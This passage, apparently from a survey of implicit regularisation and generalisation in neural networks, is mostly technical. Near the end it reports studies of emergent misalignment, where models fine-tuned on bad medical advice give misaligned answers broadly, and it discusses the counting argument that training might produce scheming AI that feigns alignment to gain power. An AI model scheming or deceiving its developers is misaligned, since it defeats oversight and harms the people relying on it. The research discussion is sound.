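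### Penalties fixed in advance

For a linear model trained from zero, the weight norm works as a fixed penalty R. It also works for a single unit σ(w·x) if σ is strictly increasing, because each label then determines w·x, which reduces the problem to the linear case.

Vardi and Shamir proved that no fixed R works for a single ReLU unit, max(0, w·x). They used three training inputs, (3, −1, 0), (4, 2, 0) and (0, γ, γ), with labels 16, 18 and 0. The weights (5, −1, s) fit all three labels for any s ≤ 0, because the third sum, γ(s − 1), is never positive, so the ReLU outputs 0. The norm is smallest at s = 0. The table shows where gradient descent with infinitesimally small steps ends when it starts from zero.

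| γ | Third weight s after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 1 | between −0.045 and −0.035 |
| 2 | between −0.12 and −0.10 |
| 5 | between −0.22 and −0.20 |

Early in training, the second weight rises above zero, so the unit responds to the third input although the label there is 0. The gradient then pushes the second and third weights down, more strongly for larger γ, until their sum is negative. The unit then stops responding to this input, and the third weight never changes again.

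Suppose that training always minimises some fixed R. All the weights (5, −1, s) with s ≤ 0 fit all four data sets. Training ends at s = 0 when γ = 0 and at about s = −0.04 when γ = 1, so R must take its lowest value among these weights at both points. Rotating the inputs rotates the final weights, and multiplying the labels by a positive constant multiplies the weights by the same constant, so the same equality holds for many other pairs of weights. Vardi and Shamir linked these pairs and proved that R must have the same value for all nonzero weights, which means it cannot favour any of them over the others.

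For a single ReLU unit, a penalty on the norm of the weights is still a good approximation to the implicit regularisation. Vardi and Shamir showed that if gradient flow starts at zero and fits the data, the final norm is at most twice the smallest norm that fits the data. Gradient flow never increases the distance to any weights w* that fit the data, so the final weights are within ‖w*‖ of w*, and their norm is at most 2‖w*‖. Standard bounds on test error need only a limit on the norm, so an approximate penalty can be enough to explain why the unit generalises.

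Adding a trainable output weight v, giving v · max(0, w·x), does not help much. Training from near zero keeps |v| and ‖w‖ almost equal, and R can express this balance but cannot favour some balanced weights over others. Vardi and Shamir's proof of this relies on an assumption that they checked only by experiment. An exact description is possible for some data sets. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* cites a proof that, if the training inputs are at right angles to one another and the starting weights meet certain conditions, gradient flow on a two-layer ReLU network reaches a zero-loss solution with the smallest norm.

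### A matrix that grows without limit

Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a matrix factorisation problem in which training can push every norm to infinity. This counts against the conjecture by Gunasekar and colleagues that implicit regularisation in matrix factorisation can be written as a fixed penalty on the nuclear norm.

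The task is to complete a 2 by 2 matrix, written as a product of two or more trainable matrices. The top-right and bottom-left entries should be 1 and the bottom-right entry 0. The top-left entry, x, is unknown. Setting x = 0 gives the smallest nuclear norm and the smallest sum of squares.

Every matrix that fits has determinant x · 0 − 1 · 1 = −1. But gradient flow never changes the sign of the determinant if the starting weights are balanced across the factors, which is roughly true of small random weights. With common random initialisations, the determinant starts positive half the time, and it must then stay positive while the other three entries approach 1, 1 and 0. If the bottom-right entry has fallen to 0.01 and the other two are close to 1, x must be about 100 or more. So as the loss goes to zero, x goes to infinity, and so does every norm of the matrix.

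Meanwhile, the matrix gets closer to rank 1. The matrix with rows (100, 1) and (1, 0.01) has rank 1 and misses the training data by only 0.01. Razin and Cohen therefore suggest that low rank describes this training better than a small norm does. However, every matrix that fits the data exactly has rank 2, so training approaches rank 1 but cannot reach it and fit the data exactly.

The effect does not require the last entry to be exactly 0. If it is 0.01 and the determinant starts positive, x must end at 100 or more, so the norm is finite but far above the smallest possible. Razin and Cohen proved that the loss reaches zero for two factors whose product starts as a small positive multiple of the identity matrix, and they relied on experiments for other cases. Their result rules out norms as R but leaves open other functions of the weights, whereas the result for a single ReLU unit rules out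 every function.

### Convex problems

*Can Implicit Bias Explain Generalization?* (Dauber, Feder and colleagues, 2020) studies problems in which the loss on each example is a convex function of the weights. On these problems, SGD's expected test loss after T examples is guaranteed to exceed the best possible by at most Bρ/√T, where B limits the norm of the weights and ρ limits how steep the losses are. Minimising the training loss without regularisation can fail on such problems, while adding a suitable penalty succeeds. This raises the question of whether SGD succeeds by applying a hidden penalty.

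One of their constructions has two weights and a loss that is zero on the half-line of points (α, 1) with α ≥ 0. The loss elsewhere is half the squared distance to this half-line, but with distance measured so that

distance² = a² + ab + b²

for a displacement (a, b). The zero-loss point closest to the start in the ordinary sense is (0, 1). But the first gradient step from zero points along (½, 1), so the weights drift to the right before they turn straight up. With very small steps they end at about (0.19, 1).

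If the loss is instead half the ordinary squared distance to the line of points (α, 1), gradient descent goes to (0, 1). Both end points have zero loss in both problems, so for a fixed R to account for both results, no zero-loss point could have a lower R than either. This rules out any strongly convex R, such as the squared norm, because it is lower at their midpoint, which also has zero loss. Dauber and colleagues extended the argument to every fixed R that is not constant away from zero, excluding some pathological functions. For each such R, there is a problem on which SGD returns weights even though other weights have a strictly lower R and no higher training loss.

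They then let R depend on the distribution the data come from, though not on the particular sample. Their construction has many separate pairs of weights, about as many as there are examples. Each example involves one pair and pushes it in one of two directions, chosen at random. Both directions lead to weights with the same loss on every example, so the choice between them is effectively random. Two samples therefore lead to distant weights that are equally good on both samples. No strongly convex R can favour both sets of weights, even one designed for this distribution.

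A further result applies to any penalty R. It concerns the set of weights whose training loss and R are both no higher than those of SGD's solution. In the example given, with probability at least 1/10, this set is so large that an arbitrary choice from it could overfit on some other convex problem. Knowing R therefore does not explain SGD's success without further facts about the problem.

This does not rule out a bias in SGD, and Dauber and colleagues accept that some implicit bias always exists. The weights their argument excludes might all generalise on the original problem. The result also needs the number of weights to be at least proportional to the number of training examples. With many more examples than weights, a limit on the norm is enough to guarantee a small generalisation gap. The problems they construct are designed to be awkward, and none of them is a neural network.

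### Replacing the noise in SGD

Several useful penalties depend on the training data in a simple way. The penalty that matches early stopping in linear regression is built from the training inputs, and Smith and colleagues' penalty for SGD is built from the gradients on batches. In *Stochastic Training is Not Necessary for Generalization*, Geiping, Goldblum and colleagues (2021) tested whether the SGD penalty could replace random batches. They trained a residual network, ResNet-18, on CIFAR-10 with random crops and flips, and computed every step from all 50,000 images. The changes in the table accumulate from the second row down.

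| Training | Steps | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with batches of 128 | 117,000 | 95.70% |
| Full batch, SGD settings | 300 | 75.42% |
| Ten times as many steps, new step-size schedule | 3,000 | 87.36% |
| Gradient clipping | 3,000 | 93.85% |
| Gradient penalty, doubled step size | 3,000 | 95.54% |
| Penalty on blocks of 32 images instead of 128 | 3,000 | 95.68% |

Gradient clipping caps the length of the gradient, which limits how far one step can go. The penalty comes from Smith and colleagues' formula and is computed over fixed blocks of images with the current step size. Doubling the step size without the penalty slightly lowered accuracy, to 93.75 per cent, so the penalty accounts for the last improvement. Adding the same penalty to SGD made no significant difference, as expected if SGD already applies it implicitly.

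The same settings matched or beat SGD on two larger residual networks and a DenseNet. On VGG-16, Geiping and colleagues had to loosen the clipping, and the modified full-batch training reached 93.91 per cent against 94.42 for SGD. Random augmentation also adds noise, so they trained on a fixed set of ten augmented copies of each image as well. There the full-batch method reached 95.11 per cent and SGD 95.20. Without augmentation, the full-batch method reached 89.17 per cent and SGD 90.07 after retuning.

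These results are strong evidence that image classifiers do not need random batches to generalise, but weaker evidence that a penalty can replace SGD. About 18 of the 20 percentage points came from longer training, the new schedule and clipping, which change the path of training without adding a term to the loss. The penalty also shrinks with the step size, so no single R applies to the whole run. Finally, two networks can have the same accuracy without computing the same function.

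### Penalties fitted after training

If the penalty R can be chosen after training, then for a convex loss there is always an R that makes the final weights minimise the loss plus R. Let ŵ be the final weights and g the gradient of the loss there. The penalty ½‖w − ŵ − g‖² has gradient −g at ŵ, which cancels the gradient of the loss, so ŵ minimises the sum. This works for any ŵ, including weights picked at random. A fitted penalty is therefore informative only if it comes from a restricted family, and ideally it should also predict the result of another run.

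Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, fit penalties from families with a few adjustable numbers. They assume that the final weights minimise loss + R, which means that the two gradients must cancel:

∇R = −∇loss

Both gradients can be computed at the final weights. The method then chooses the numbers in R that make the squared difference between the two sides as small as possible. Its measure of fit is

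R²_grad = 1 − ‖∇loss + ∇R‖² / ‖∇loss‖²

which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 if R does no better than having no penalty.

After one gradient step of size 0.1 on the example with input (1, 2) and label 5, the weights are (0.5, 1) and the gradient is (−2.5, −5). The penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² has gradient λ · (0.5, 1), so λ = 5 gives a perfect match, which agrees with the comparison between early stopping and ridge regression. The penalty λ(|w₁| + |w₂|) fits best at λ = 3.75, with a score of 0.9. But the loss plus this second penalty has its minimum at (0, 1.56), far from (0.5, 1), so a high score does not show that a penalty can replace the training procedure.

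Even a perfect score does not identify the penalty. For the same run,

½(3w₁² + 2w₁w₂ + 4.5w₂²)

also gives a perfect match, and minimising the loss with it gives (0.5, 1) too. The two penalties disagree on other data. With the input (2, 0) and label 5, one gradient step leads to (1, 0), while ridge regression with λ = 5 gives (1.11, 0) and the other penalty gives (1.48, −0.33). Neither is a rule for what one gradient step does in general.

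Rudoler and colleagues first tested the method on known penalties. They trained ReLU networks with penalties on the absolute values and squares of the weights, using 36 combinations of penalty strengths. The method recovered intermediate strengths accurately. It was less accurate for very weak penalties, which had too little effect on the gradient, and for very strong ones, which pushed most weights close to zero, where the smoothed absolute-value penalty resembles a squared one.

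They then studied early stopping in linear regression with 1,000 examples and ten weights. The penalty known from theory is a 10 by 10 symmetric matrix with 55 separate entries, but one run gives only ten equations. Using ten runs with the same inputs but different labels, they recovered the whole matrix. With a single run, they set the off-diagonal entries to zero and solved for the ten diagonal ones. The resulting matrix was wrong, but retraining with it gave exactly the weights that early stopping had produced.

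Recovering the whole penalty matrix worked because the true penalty depends on the inputs, which all the runs shared. When the researchers instead resampled the rows of one data set, each sample had its own true matrix and recovery was worse. With little noise in the labels, the recovered matrix was less accurate than a guess of no penalty.

For dropout, Rudoler and colleagues trained 480 networks on MNIST, with dropout rates from 0 to 0.5, and fitted the penalty λ‖θ‖², where θ contains all weights and biases. In narrow networks the fitted λ rose at high dropout rates, while in wide networks it stayed flat or fell. The fit was poor throughout. Every fitted λ was positive, even without dropout, so the estimates may partly reflect incomplete training.

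They checked the result by retraining ten of the networks that had used a dropout rate of 0.3, starting from the same weights. Median test accuracy was 98.35 per cent with dropout, 97.86 per cent without it, and 97.85 per cent with the fitted penalty in its place, so the penalty reproduced none of dropout's benefit.

One likely reason is that all these networks classified every training image correctly, so the gradient was almost zero at the end of training. The fitted λ was only about one billionth. The method has the same problem with the fully trained two-weight model. At (1, 2) the gradient is zero, so the fitted λ is zero, even though gradient descent starting from zero reached the smallest weights that fit. Fitting R to the final gradient therefore cannot detect which interpolating solutions training tends to reach.

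The answer also depends on which kinds of penalty are allowed. Wei and colleagues' formulas matched dropout's performance, but they depend on the data and include the noise in the updates, neither of which a penalty on the size of the weights can express.

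## Which kind of regularisation accounts for generalisation?

An overparameterised network can express many functions that fit the training data but fail on unseen data, yet training usually finds one that generalises better. This could be due to explicit regularisers, the optimiser or the architecture. Several groups have tried to separate their effects by removing or replacing one at a time.

### Switching the regularisers off

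Zhang and colleagues concluded that explicit regularisation is "neither necessary nor by itself sufficient for controlling generalization error". They count weight decay, dropout and data augmentation as explicit regularisation, and they argue that it is not necessary because networks trained without it still generalise well. The table gives test accuracy with the true labels.

| Network | Data | With regularisers | Without | Difference |
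|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | CIFAR-10 | 89.05% | 85.75% | 3.3 |
| Small AlexNet | CIFAR-10 | 81.22% | 76.07% | 5.2 |
| Three hidden layers, fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 53.35% | 52.39% | 1.0 |
| One hidden layer, fully connected | CIFAR-10 | 50.39% | 50.51% | −0.1 |
| Inception v3 | ImageNet | 77.84% | 59.80% | 18.0 |

Only Inception v3 used dropout, and the fully connected networks used only weight decay.

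Other influences stayed in place when the regularisers were off. The small Inception network kept batch normalisation, which added 3 to 4 points, and all the CIFAR-10 networks were trained by SGD with momentum and a step size that fell by 5 per cent per epoch. Architecture had the largest effect. Without regularisers, the small Inception network beat the better of the two fully connected networks by 33 points, ten times what its own regularisers contributed. If H₀ is a large enough fully connected network, convolution counts as explicit regularisation by Hernández-García's definition, and the 33 points are partly evidence in favour of explicit regularisation.

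How well the unregularised networks generalise depends on whether they are compared with chance or with regularised networks. Without regularisers, Inception v3 reached 59.80 per cent test accuracy on ImageNet, far above the 0.1 per cent expected from guessing among its 1,000 classes. But its test error was nearly double that of the regularised network, at 40 per cent compared with 22, and the gap between training and test accuracy was 40 points instead of 14. Augmentation alone brought test accuracy back up to 72.95 per cent.

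Zhang and colleagues argue that changing the architecture brings bigger gains than regularisation. They point out that Inception v3, trained without regularisation, had the right class among its five best guesses for 80.38 per cent of the test images, not far below the 83.6 per cent of AlexNet, the winner of the 2012 ImageNet competition. With all its regularisers, however, Inception v3 reached 93.92 per cent. The regularisers therefore added 13.5 points, more than the regularised network's 10.3-point lead over AlexNet.

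In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) separate two easily confused questions: why high-capacity models generalise at all, and how to improve a model that already generalises. Zhang and colleagues' results are good evidence that added regularisers do not explain why these models generalise, although on ImageNet they are a large part of how to improve one that already does.

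The claim that explicit regularisation is not sufficient for generalisation rests on experiments with random labels. A regulariser that controlled the gap between training and test error by itself would have to prevent the network from memorising such labels, but Inception v3 with dropout and weight decay fitted 91 per cent of the random ImageNet labels. The gap was also large on true labels, where the fully connected network with three hidden layers, trained with weight decay, classified every training image correctly but only 53 per cent of the test images.

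This conclusion holds for the strengths that Zhang and colleagues used, since they only compared networks trained with and without each regulariser. Arpit and colleagues varied the strength and found that dropout could reduce memorisation without harming accuracy on real data.

### Starting SGD in a bad place

If added regularisers do not make generalisation possible, the optimiser might. In linear models, gradient descent from zero finds the minimum-norm solution, which Zhang and colleagues computed by solving a system with one equation per training example. On raw MNIST images, the solution had a test error of 1.2 per cent, and adding a penalty did not reduce this. Applying a wavelet transform to the images first halved the error to 0.6 per cent, although the norm of the solution rose from about 220 to 390. A small norm therefore helps to choose among solutions for a given representation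 of the images, but it does not show which representation is better.

Deep networks have many more solutions that the optimiser could reach. In *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2019) tested how reliably SGD finds ones that generalise when the starting weights are changed. They made several copies of each training image, set a random tenth of the pixels in each copy to zero, gave every copy a random label, and trained the network until it had memorised them. They then trained the same network on the original images with the true labels. Building these adversarial starting weights requires the training images but not their true labels.

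The table gives test accuracy for ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10. Momentum means that each step also continues partly in the direction of earlier steps.

| Added to plain SGD | Random start | Adversarial start |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| Data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| Weight decay | 87.4% | 83.2% |
| Momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| Augmentation and weight decay | 94.7% | 94.2% |
| All three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

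With plain SGD, the network fitted every training image from both starting points, but test accuracy differed by 29 points. The same pattern appeared in four architectures on four data sets, with drops in test accuracy of up to 40 points. The starting point determined which solution training reached, as in the two-weight model, where training from (4, −2) ended at (5, 0).

Liu and colleagues conclude that explicit regularisation plays a far larger role than researchers had thought, but their table supports a more mixed reading. Momentum is part of the optimiser and removes no functions from the model, yet by itself it nearly closed the gap between the two starting points. Weight decay and augmentation, each used alone, left a gap of about 4 points. Liu and colleagues used the usual momentum setting of 0.9, with which a steady gradient moves the weights about ten times as far as it would under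 plain SGD, so larger steps may explain how the network escapes the worse starting point. They tested only standard step sizes, and acknowledge that unusually large ones might also let plain SGD escape.

They also measured how far the weights moved from the adversarial start, as a multiple of the length of the final weight vector. For ResNet-18, the distance was about 0.2 with plain SGD and 12.4 with all three techniques. The second figure exaggerates the change in the function, because weight decay shrinks the final weights. A vector that kept its direction but shrank to a thirteenth of its original length would also give a figure of 12.

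Noise can also move a network away from a solution that generalises poorly, if the noise persists after the network fits the data. *Label Noise SGD Provably Prefers Flat Global Minimizers* (2021) describes a network that started from weights with zero training loss and 48 per cent test accuracy. Ordinary SGD would stay there, because the gradient on every batch is zero. Adding random noise to the labels during training raised test accuracy to within 1 per cent of what ordinary SGD reaches from a random start.

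These results show that SGD's bias toward good solutions is too weak to overcome every starting point. From a normal start, plain SGD reached 84.8 per cent, so the results do not show that a regulariser is needed there. Changes to the optimiser tend to matter less from a normal start. Johannsen (2026), in *Implicit Regularization and Generalization in Overparameterized Neural Networks*, found a difference of 1.61 points between small and large batches in small experiments on standard image sets.

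### Guessing the weights

A more radical test replaces gradient descent with random guessing. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need*, Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023) drew every weight at random between −1 and 1 and repeated this until the network classified all the training examples correctly, a procedure they call "guess and check". They used at most 32 training images, from two classes of MNIST or CIFAR-10, because larger sets would take too many guesses. A classifier that labelled images by coin toss would fit 16 images about once in 65,000 attempts and 32 about once in 4 billion.

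Chiang and colleagues used a version of LeNet with more than 10,000 weights, which could fit the training images while misclassifying all 10,000 test images. Guessing weights at random seldom produced such a network. Among networks with similar training loss, measured after rescaling the weights, those found by guessing did about as well on the test images as those trained by SGD. Chiang and colleagues proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalise well take up far more of the weight space than those that do not. SGD would then find weights that generalise well mainly because most of the weights that fit the training data do so.

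Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced much of this agreement to how the weights were initialised for SGD. Weights drawn between −1 and 1 give LeNet large outputs, so the loss is already low once the network classifies the training examples correctly. The gradients are then tiny, and SGD stops improving the network while the decision boundary is still close to the training examples. Guessing is unaffected, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network does not change its predicted labels.

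Using 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, Peleg and Hein produced 2,000 networks by guessing weights and 2,000 by each SGD method. Guessed networks averaged 82.8 per cent test accuracy, and SGD from the original initialisation averaged 83.6. With a standard initialisation that scales the weights to the size of each layer, SGD reached 96.3 per cent. This suggests that networks as good as those SGD finds from this initialisation take up only a small part of the weight space that fits 16 images. SGD also improved almost every guessed network when it started from that network's weights, so weights that fit the data by chance do not trap SGD in poor solutions the way weights that have memorised random labels do.

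Peleg and Hein then varied the size of the network. Widening the layers made SGD-trained networks more accurate but hardly changed the accuracy of guessed networks, or the chance that a guess fitted the data, so they attribute the benefit of width to the optimiser. Adding layers made guessed networks less accurate and SGD-trained networks either less accurate or about the same, which they attribute to the architecture. They do not claim that depth hurts in general, because they could only test very small training sets.

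Peleg and Hein's results on width contradict those of Chiang and colleagues, who found that guessed networks improve as they get wider. Chiang and colleagues compared networks that had equal loss once each network's output was divided by a product of its weight norms. Peleg and Hein instead divided the output by an estimate of how steeply it changes with the input, and found that guessed networks with equal loss got worse with width. Their main conclusion rests on plain test accuracy, which doesn't depend on how the output is scaled.

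In matrix factorisation, guessing provably generalises worse as the matrices get wider, in a setting where gradient descent does better. But guessing generalises better as the number of matrices grows. Depth therefore helps guessing in the theory but hurts it in Peleg and Hein's experiments, so neither result is a general rule about architecture.

The amount of training data matters as well. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) studied convolutional networks whose weights could only be +1 or −1, so each network has a finite number of weight settings. The method is a random walk that flips a few weights at a time and steers towards combinations of training and test accuracy that it has rarely visited. It uses the amount of steering required to estimate how many weight settings produce each combination. This method could handle ten classes and up to 600 training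 images, far more than is possible by guessing weight settings.

The table gives results for their basic network on MNIST. The second column is the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit every training image, which is roughly the accuracy guess and check would give.

| Training images | Random weights that fit | Full-batch gradient descent | SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 55.9% |
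| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 78.3% |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 81.7% |

Pakman and colleagues tested three architectures on two data sets. In all six cases, gradient training's lead shrank as the training set grew from 30 to 300 images. From 300 to 600 images, SGD's lead grew slightly in three cases, and at 600 images gradient training was still 5 to 14 points ahead. They suggest that the optimiser matters most when data are scarce and the architecture matters more as data accumulate. This would reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with separate estimates by Yang and colleagues, in which typical networks that fit the training data matched or beat SGD on larger training sets.

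The trend depends on how one measures the lead. With 30 images, the random networks in the table made 1.7 times as many test errors as full-batch gradient descent, and with 600 images they made 2.2 times as many. Compared with SGD, the ratio fell from 1.6 to 1.4. The experiments show that random networks that fit the training data improve quickly with more data, but they do not show that the choice of optimiser stops mattering.

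### How many weight settings each function receives

Random weights can generalise only if they favour some functions over others. A single unit with two inputs, each 0 or 1, shows how this can happen. The unit answers "yes" if w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b is above zero, and each of its three weights is either +1 or −1. The inputs have four possible combinations, so there are 16 possible functions but only eight weight settings. Three settings give the function that always answers "no". Five other functions come from one setting each, and the remaining ten come from none.

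Now suppose that the training data contain the inputs (0, 0) and (1, 0), both labelled "no". Four of the 16 rules fit these data, and two of those four output "no" at (1, 1). Four weight settings also fit the data, and three of them produce the rule that always outputs "no". A learner that picks among the four rules at random outputs "no" at (1, 1) half the time, while one that picks among the four weight settings at random does so three quarters of the time.

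Mingard and colleagues measured this preference in a network with ten layers and seven yes-or-no inputs. The inputs have 128 combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸ possible rules, and the network can express them all. They drew 100 million random settings of the weights and recorded which rule each one produced. They measured a rule's complexity by how far a compression program could shorten the list of its 128 answers.

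The share of weight settings that produce a given rule falls roughly exponentially as the rule's complexity rises. But the number of rules grows exponentially with complexity, so a learner that picked rules at random would almost always pick a complex one. When the random weights were small, the two effects cancelled out, and the network was about equally likely to produce a rule at any level of complexity.

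Mingard and colleagues could weaken the network's preference for simple rules by drawing larger starting weights, because it used tanh instead of ReLU. With weights eight times as large, the simplest rules were still about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average rule, but not likely enough to offset the greater number of complex rules. The researchers then trained the network from both the original and the larger weights on half of the 128 inputs, using a variant of SGD. When the target rule was simple, the version with larger starting weights made many more errors on the other half. Both versions did poorly when the target was very complex. A learner that chose at random among all the rules that fitted the training inputs did no better than chance.

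Both versions of this network have the same representational capacity, and both could fit the training data. They differ in what share of weight settings produces each function. Neither representational nor effective capacity reflects this difference, because both are defined as sets of functions. An older term for this is a preference bias. It depends on the distribution of the random weights as well as the architecture, although for ReLU networks the size of the weights makes little difference.

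Mingard and colleagues tested how this preference interacts with explicit regularisation by discarding every function above a chosen level of complexity. This limit is explicit regularisation by Hernández-García's definition because it shrinks the hypothesis class. A learner with no preference for simple functions made steadily more errors as they raised the limit above the complexity of the target. The error of the network with small starting weights hardly changed, because it seldom chose complex functions anyway. When the limit was below the complexity of the target, the learners typically could not fit the training data. Explicit regularisation therefore helped most when the learner had no preference for simple functions.

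In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024) use the same idea to reinterpret guess and check. They reproduced Chiang and colleagues' results with a different loss function, but could not do so with an architecture they had designed to have no preference for simple functions. On their account, guessing works because ordinary networks with random weights compute simple functions, and a simple function that fits the training data is likely to generalise.

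The volume of weight space around one solution does not determine how likely training is to find that kind of solution. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that solutions deliberately trained to generalise badly take up much less volume than ordinary ones, which may explain why normal training does not find them. But a kind of solution can also be common because it occupies many small regions.

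### Harmful advice, narrow and general

A preference for simple functions can also produce unwanted behaviour. When language models are fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller data set) on examples of harmful behaviour in one domain, they often become harmful in others, an effect called emergent misalignment. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that a survey of experts before publication showed that the result was highly unexpected. It also reports the effect in three families of models and in models with as few as 0.5 billion weights.

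Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, fine-tuned a model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice. The model then gave bad advice on about 60 per cent of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40 per cent of general ones. They tried to make the model harmful only in medicine by mixing in good advice from other domains, but this did not work. The model was still broadly misaligned when a sixth of the data was bad advice, and when they diluted the bad advice enough to prevent this, it gave bad medical advice less than 5 per cent of the time.

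The researchers succeeded by adding a penalty to the loss that measures how far the fine-tuned model's output probabilities on non-medical questions have moved from those of the original model. With this penalty, the model gave bad medical advice up to 65 per cent of the time but gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the model returned to the general solution.

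The narrow solution is therefore within the model's representational capacity, but training on the medical data alone moves away from it. The penalty removes no functions, so by Hernández-García's definition it is not explicit regularisation, even though it adds a term to the loss. In the interpolation problems above, all the solutions fit equally well, but here the general solution had a lower training loss than the narrow one and reached it with smaller changes to the weights. Its loss also rose more slowly when the researchers added noise to those changes. The loss itself favours the general solution, so the result is only partly about implicit regularisation.

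One of the researchers suggested a reason in the discussion of the post. A narrowly misaligned model has to distinguish medical questions from others, and the cross-entropy loss penalises it heavily when it misclassifies a medical question as non-medical. A model that always gives bad advice avoids this error. The researchers had not yet tested this hypothesis.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports tests of 29 learning-rate schedules on one model and one domain. None gave both a similar or lower training loss and better behaviour in other domains. This is limited evidence, but it suggests that the preference for the general solution does not depend on the details of the schedule.

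### Counting goals

The difference between counting functions and knowing which ones training favours also matters in the debate about scheming. An AI system is scheming if it appears to share its developers' aims in order to gain power and pursue other aims later. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk, discussed a counting argument for scheming in a 2023 report. The argument is that a schemer can have almost any long-term goal, since many goals give it a reason to behave well during training, whereas a model that is not scheming must have benign motives. More possible models would therefore be schemers than not, so training seems more likely to produce one.

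In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, Belrose and Pope (2024) reply that a large number of possible schemers is no evidence that training will favour them, because the same reasoning would predict that neural networks always overfit. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images in ten classes, so there are 10^10,000 ways to label it, and almost all of them are wrong on about nine images in ten. A network that can memorise its training data could fit it perfectly and still produce any of these labellings. Trained networks usually label most of the test images correctly because training does not make all functions equally likely.

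In what he calls the "hazy" version of the counting argument, Carlsmith argues that, since many goals would lead to scheming, the possibility deserves serious weight unless there is further reason to think that training avoids it. This is more cautious than a strict count because it does not assume that all goals are equally likely. He also replied that Belrose and Pope had not covered the main arguments for scheming, because some in his report concern the path that training takes and do not rely on counting.

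Another reply is that comparing overfitting with scheming is misleading, because researchers had already spent decades finding architectures and training methods that avoid overfitting. Experiments partly support this reply, since networks do overfit badly with fully connected layers on images, with large starting weights in tanh networks, or after memorising random labels. Good generalisation therefore depends on choices that people have tested, and developers have much less experience of which choices prevent scheming.

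The comparison with overfitting shows that counting possible goals cannot settle the question. Answering it would require estimating how often training arrives at each kind of goal. Even the simpler task of estimating the share of weight settings that produce a given behaviour takes a lot of computation. Pakman and colleagues' random walk took 645 hours for one network with about 152,000 weights.

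## What each capacity can prove about test error

A guarantee about test error does not have to say how often training arrives at each function, as long as it covers every function that training might return. The bound for finite sets is the simplest guarantee of this kind. For M functions and a failure probability of δ, it allows a generalisation gap of at most

sqrt((ln M + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

A smaller set gives a stronger guarantee, so representational and effective capacity could lead to very different results for the same network.

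### Everything the network can express

At 32 bits each, the 1.65 million weights of Zhang and colleagues' small Inception network take up about 52.8 million bits, so ln M is at most about 36.6 million. With the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, the extra term comes to about 19, which makes the bound useless because an error rate cannot exceed 1. The term would fall to 1 only with about 18 million training images.

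More careful counting would not make the guarantee useful, because it has to cover the worst function in the set. Starting from Liu and colleagues' adversarial initialisation, a ResNet-18 fitted every CIFAR-10 training image but misclassified 44 per cent of the test images. Any guarantee for everything that a ResNet-18 can express must therefore allow a gap of at least 44 percentage points between training and test error.

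### Limits on the norm

Peter Bartlett showed in 1998 that the size of a network's weights can matter more than their number. He studied networks with one hidden layer of smooth units, in which the absolute values of each unit's weights add up to at most A. Their test error is at most an estimate from the training data plus a term that scales as A³/√n, where n is the number of training examples, and does not depend on the number of hidden units.

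Linear classifiers show how such bounds work. With labels y of +1 or −1, the margin of an example is y · f(x), which is positive when the classifier is right. Instead of counting mistakes, take a loss that is 1 when the margin is zero or less and falls in a straight line to 0 as the margin rises to γ. A change of 1 in the score changes this loss by at most 1/γ. Its Rademacher complexity is therefore at most 1/γ times that of the scores, which is at most Br/√n for weights of norm at most B and inputs of length at most r. This gives

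test error ≤ share of training examples with margin below γ + 2Br/(γ√n) + sqrt(ln(1/δ)/(2n))

With 50,000 examples and inputs of length 1, the middle term is 0.09 if the norm limit is 10 times the margin and 0.89 if it is 100 times. Only the ratio of the norm to the margin can matter, because a limit on the norm alone removes no classifiers.

The formula assumes a limit B fixed in advance, but weight decay sets no such limit. We can instead apply the bound separately for B = 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, with failure probabilities of δ/2, δ/4, δ/8 and so on, which add up to δ. One of these versions then covers whatever norm training ends with. For a norm of 1,000 and δ = 0.05, this only raises the ln(1/δ) term from 3.0 to 10.6. A penalty that removes no functions can therefore have almost the same guarantee as a hard limit.

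In 2015, Neyshabur, Tomioka and Srebro proved a bound for deep ReLU networks that replaces B with the product of the layers' norms, multiplied by a factor that doubles with each extra layer. Later bounds use each layer's spectral norm, which is the most the layer can stretch an input, and the distance of the weights from their starting values.

Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested two of these later bounds on MNIST. They trained networks with five layers of 1,024 units by SGD, one image at a time, until 99 per cent of the training images had a margin of at least 10. Test error fell with the number of training images roughly as n^(−0.43), but the bounds grew as n^0.68. Sixteen times as much data cut the test error to less than a third and made the bounds more than six times as large. The bounds grew because the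 product of the weight matrices' spectral norms increased about in proportion to n. The problem was less severe with larger batches.

Norms can also change a lot with little change in test error. In *Position*, Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis trained ResNet-50 on FashionMNIST, a set of small images of clothing, and measured the path norm, which combines the weights along every route from input to output. On small training sets, the norm was around 100,000 after SGD with momentum and around 0.1 after Adam with the same step size. A bound that depends on such a norm may be valid, but it is a poor predictor of which of two networks will have lower test error.

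### Only the functions that training returns

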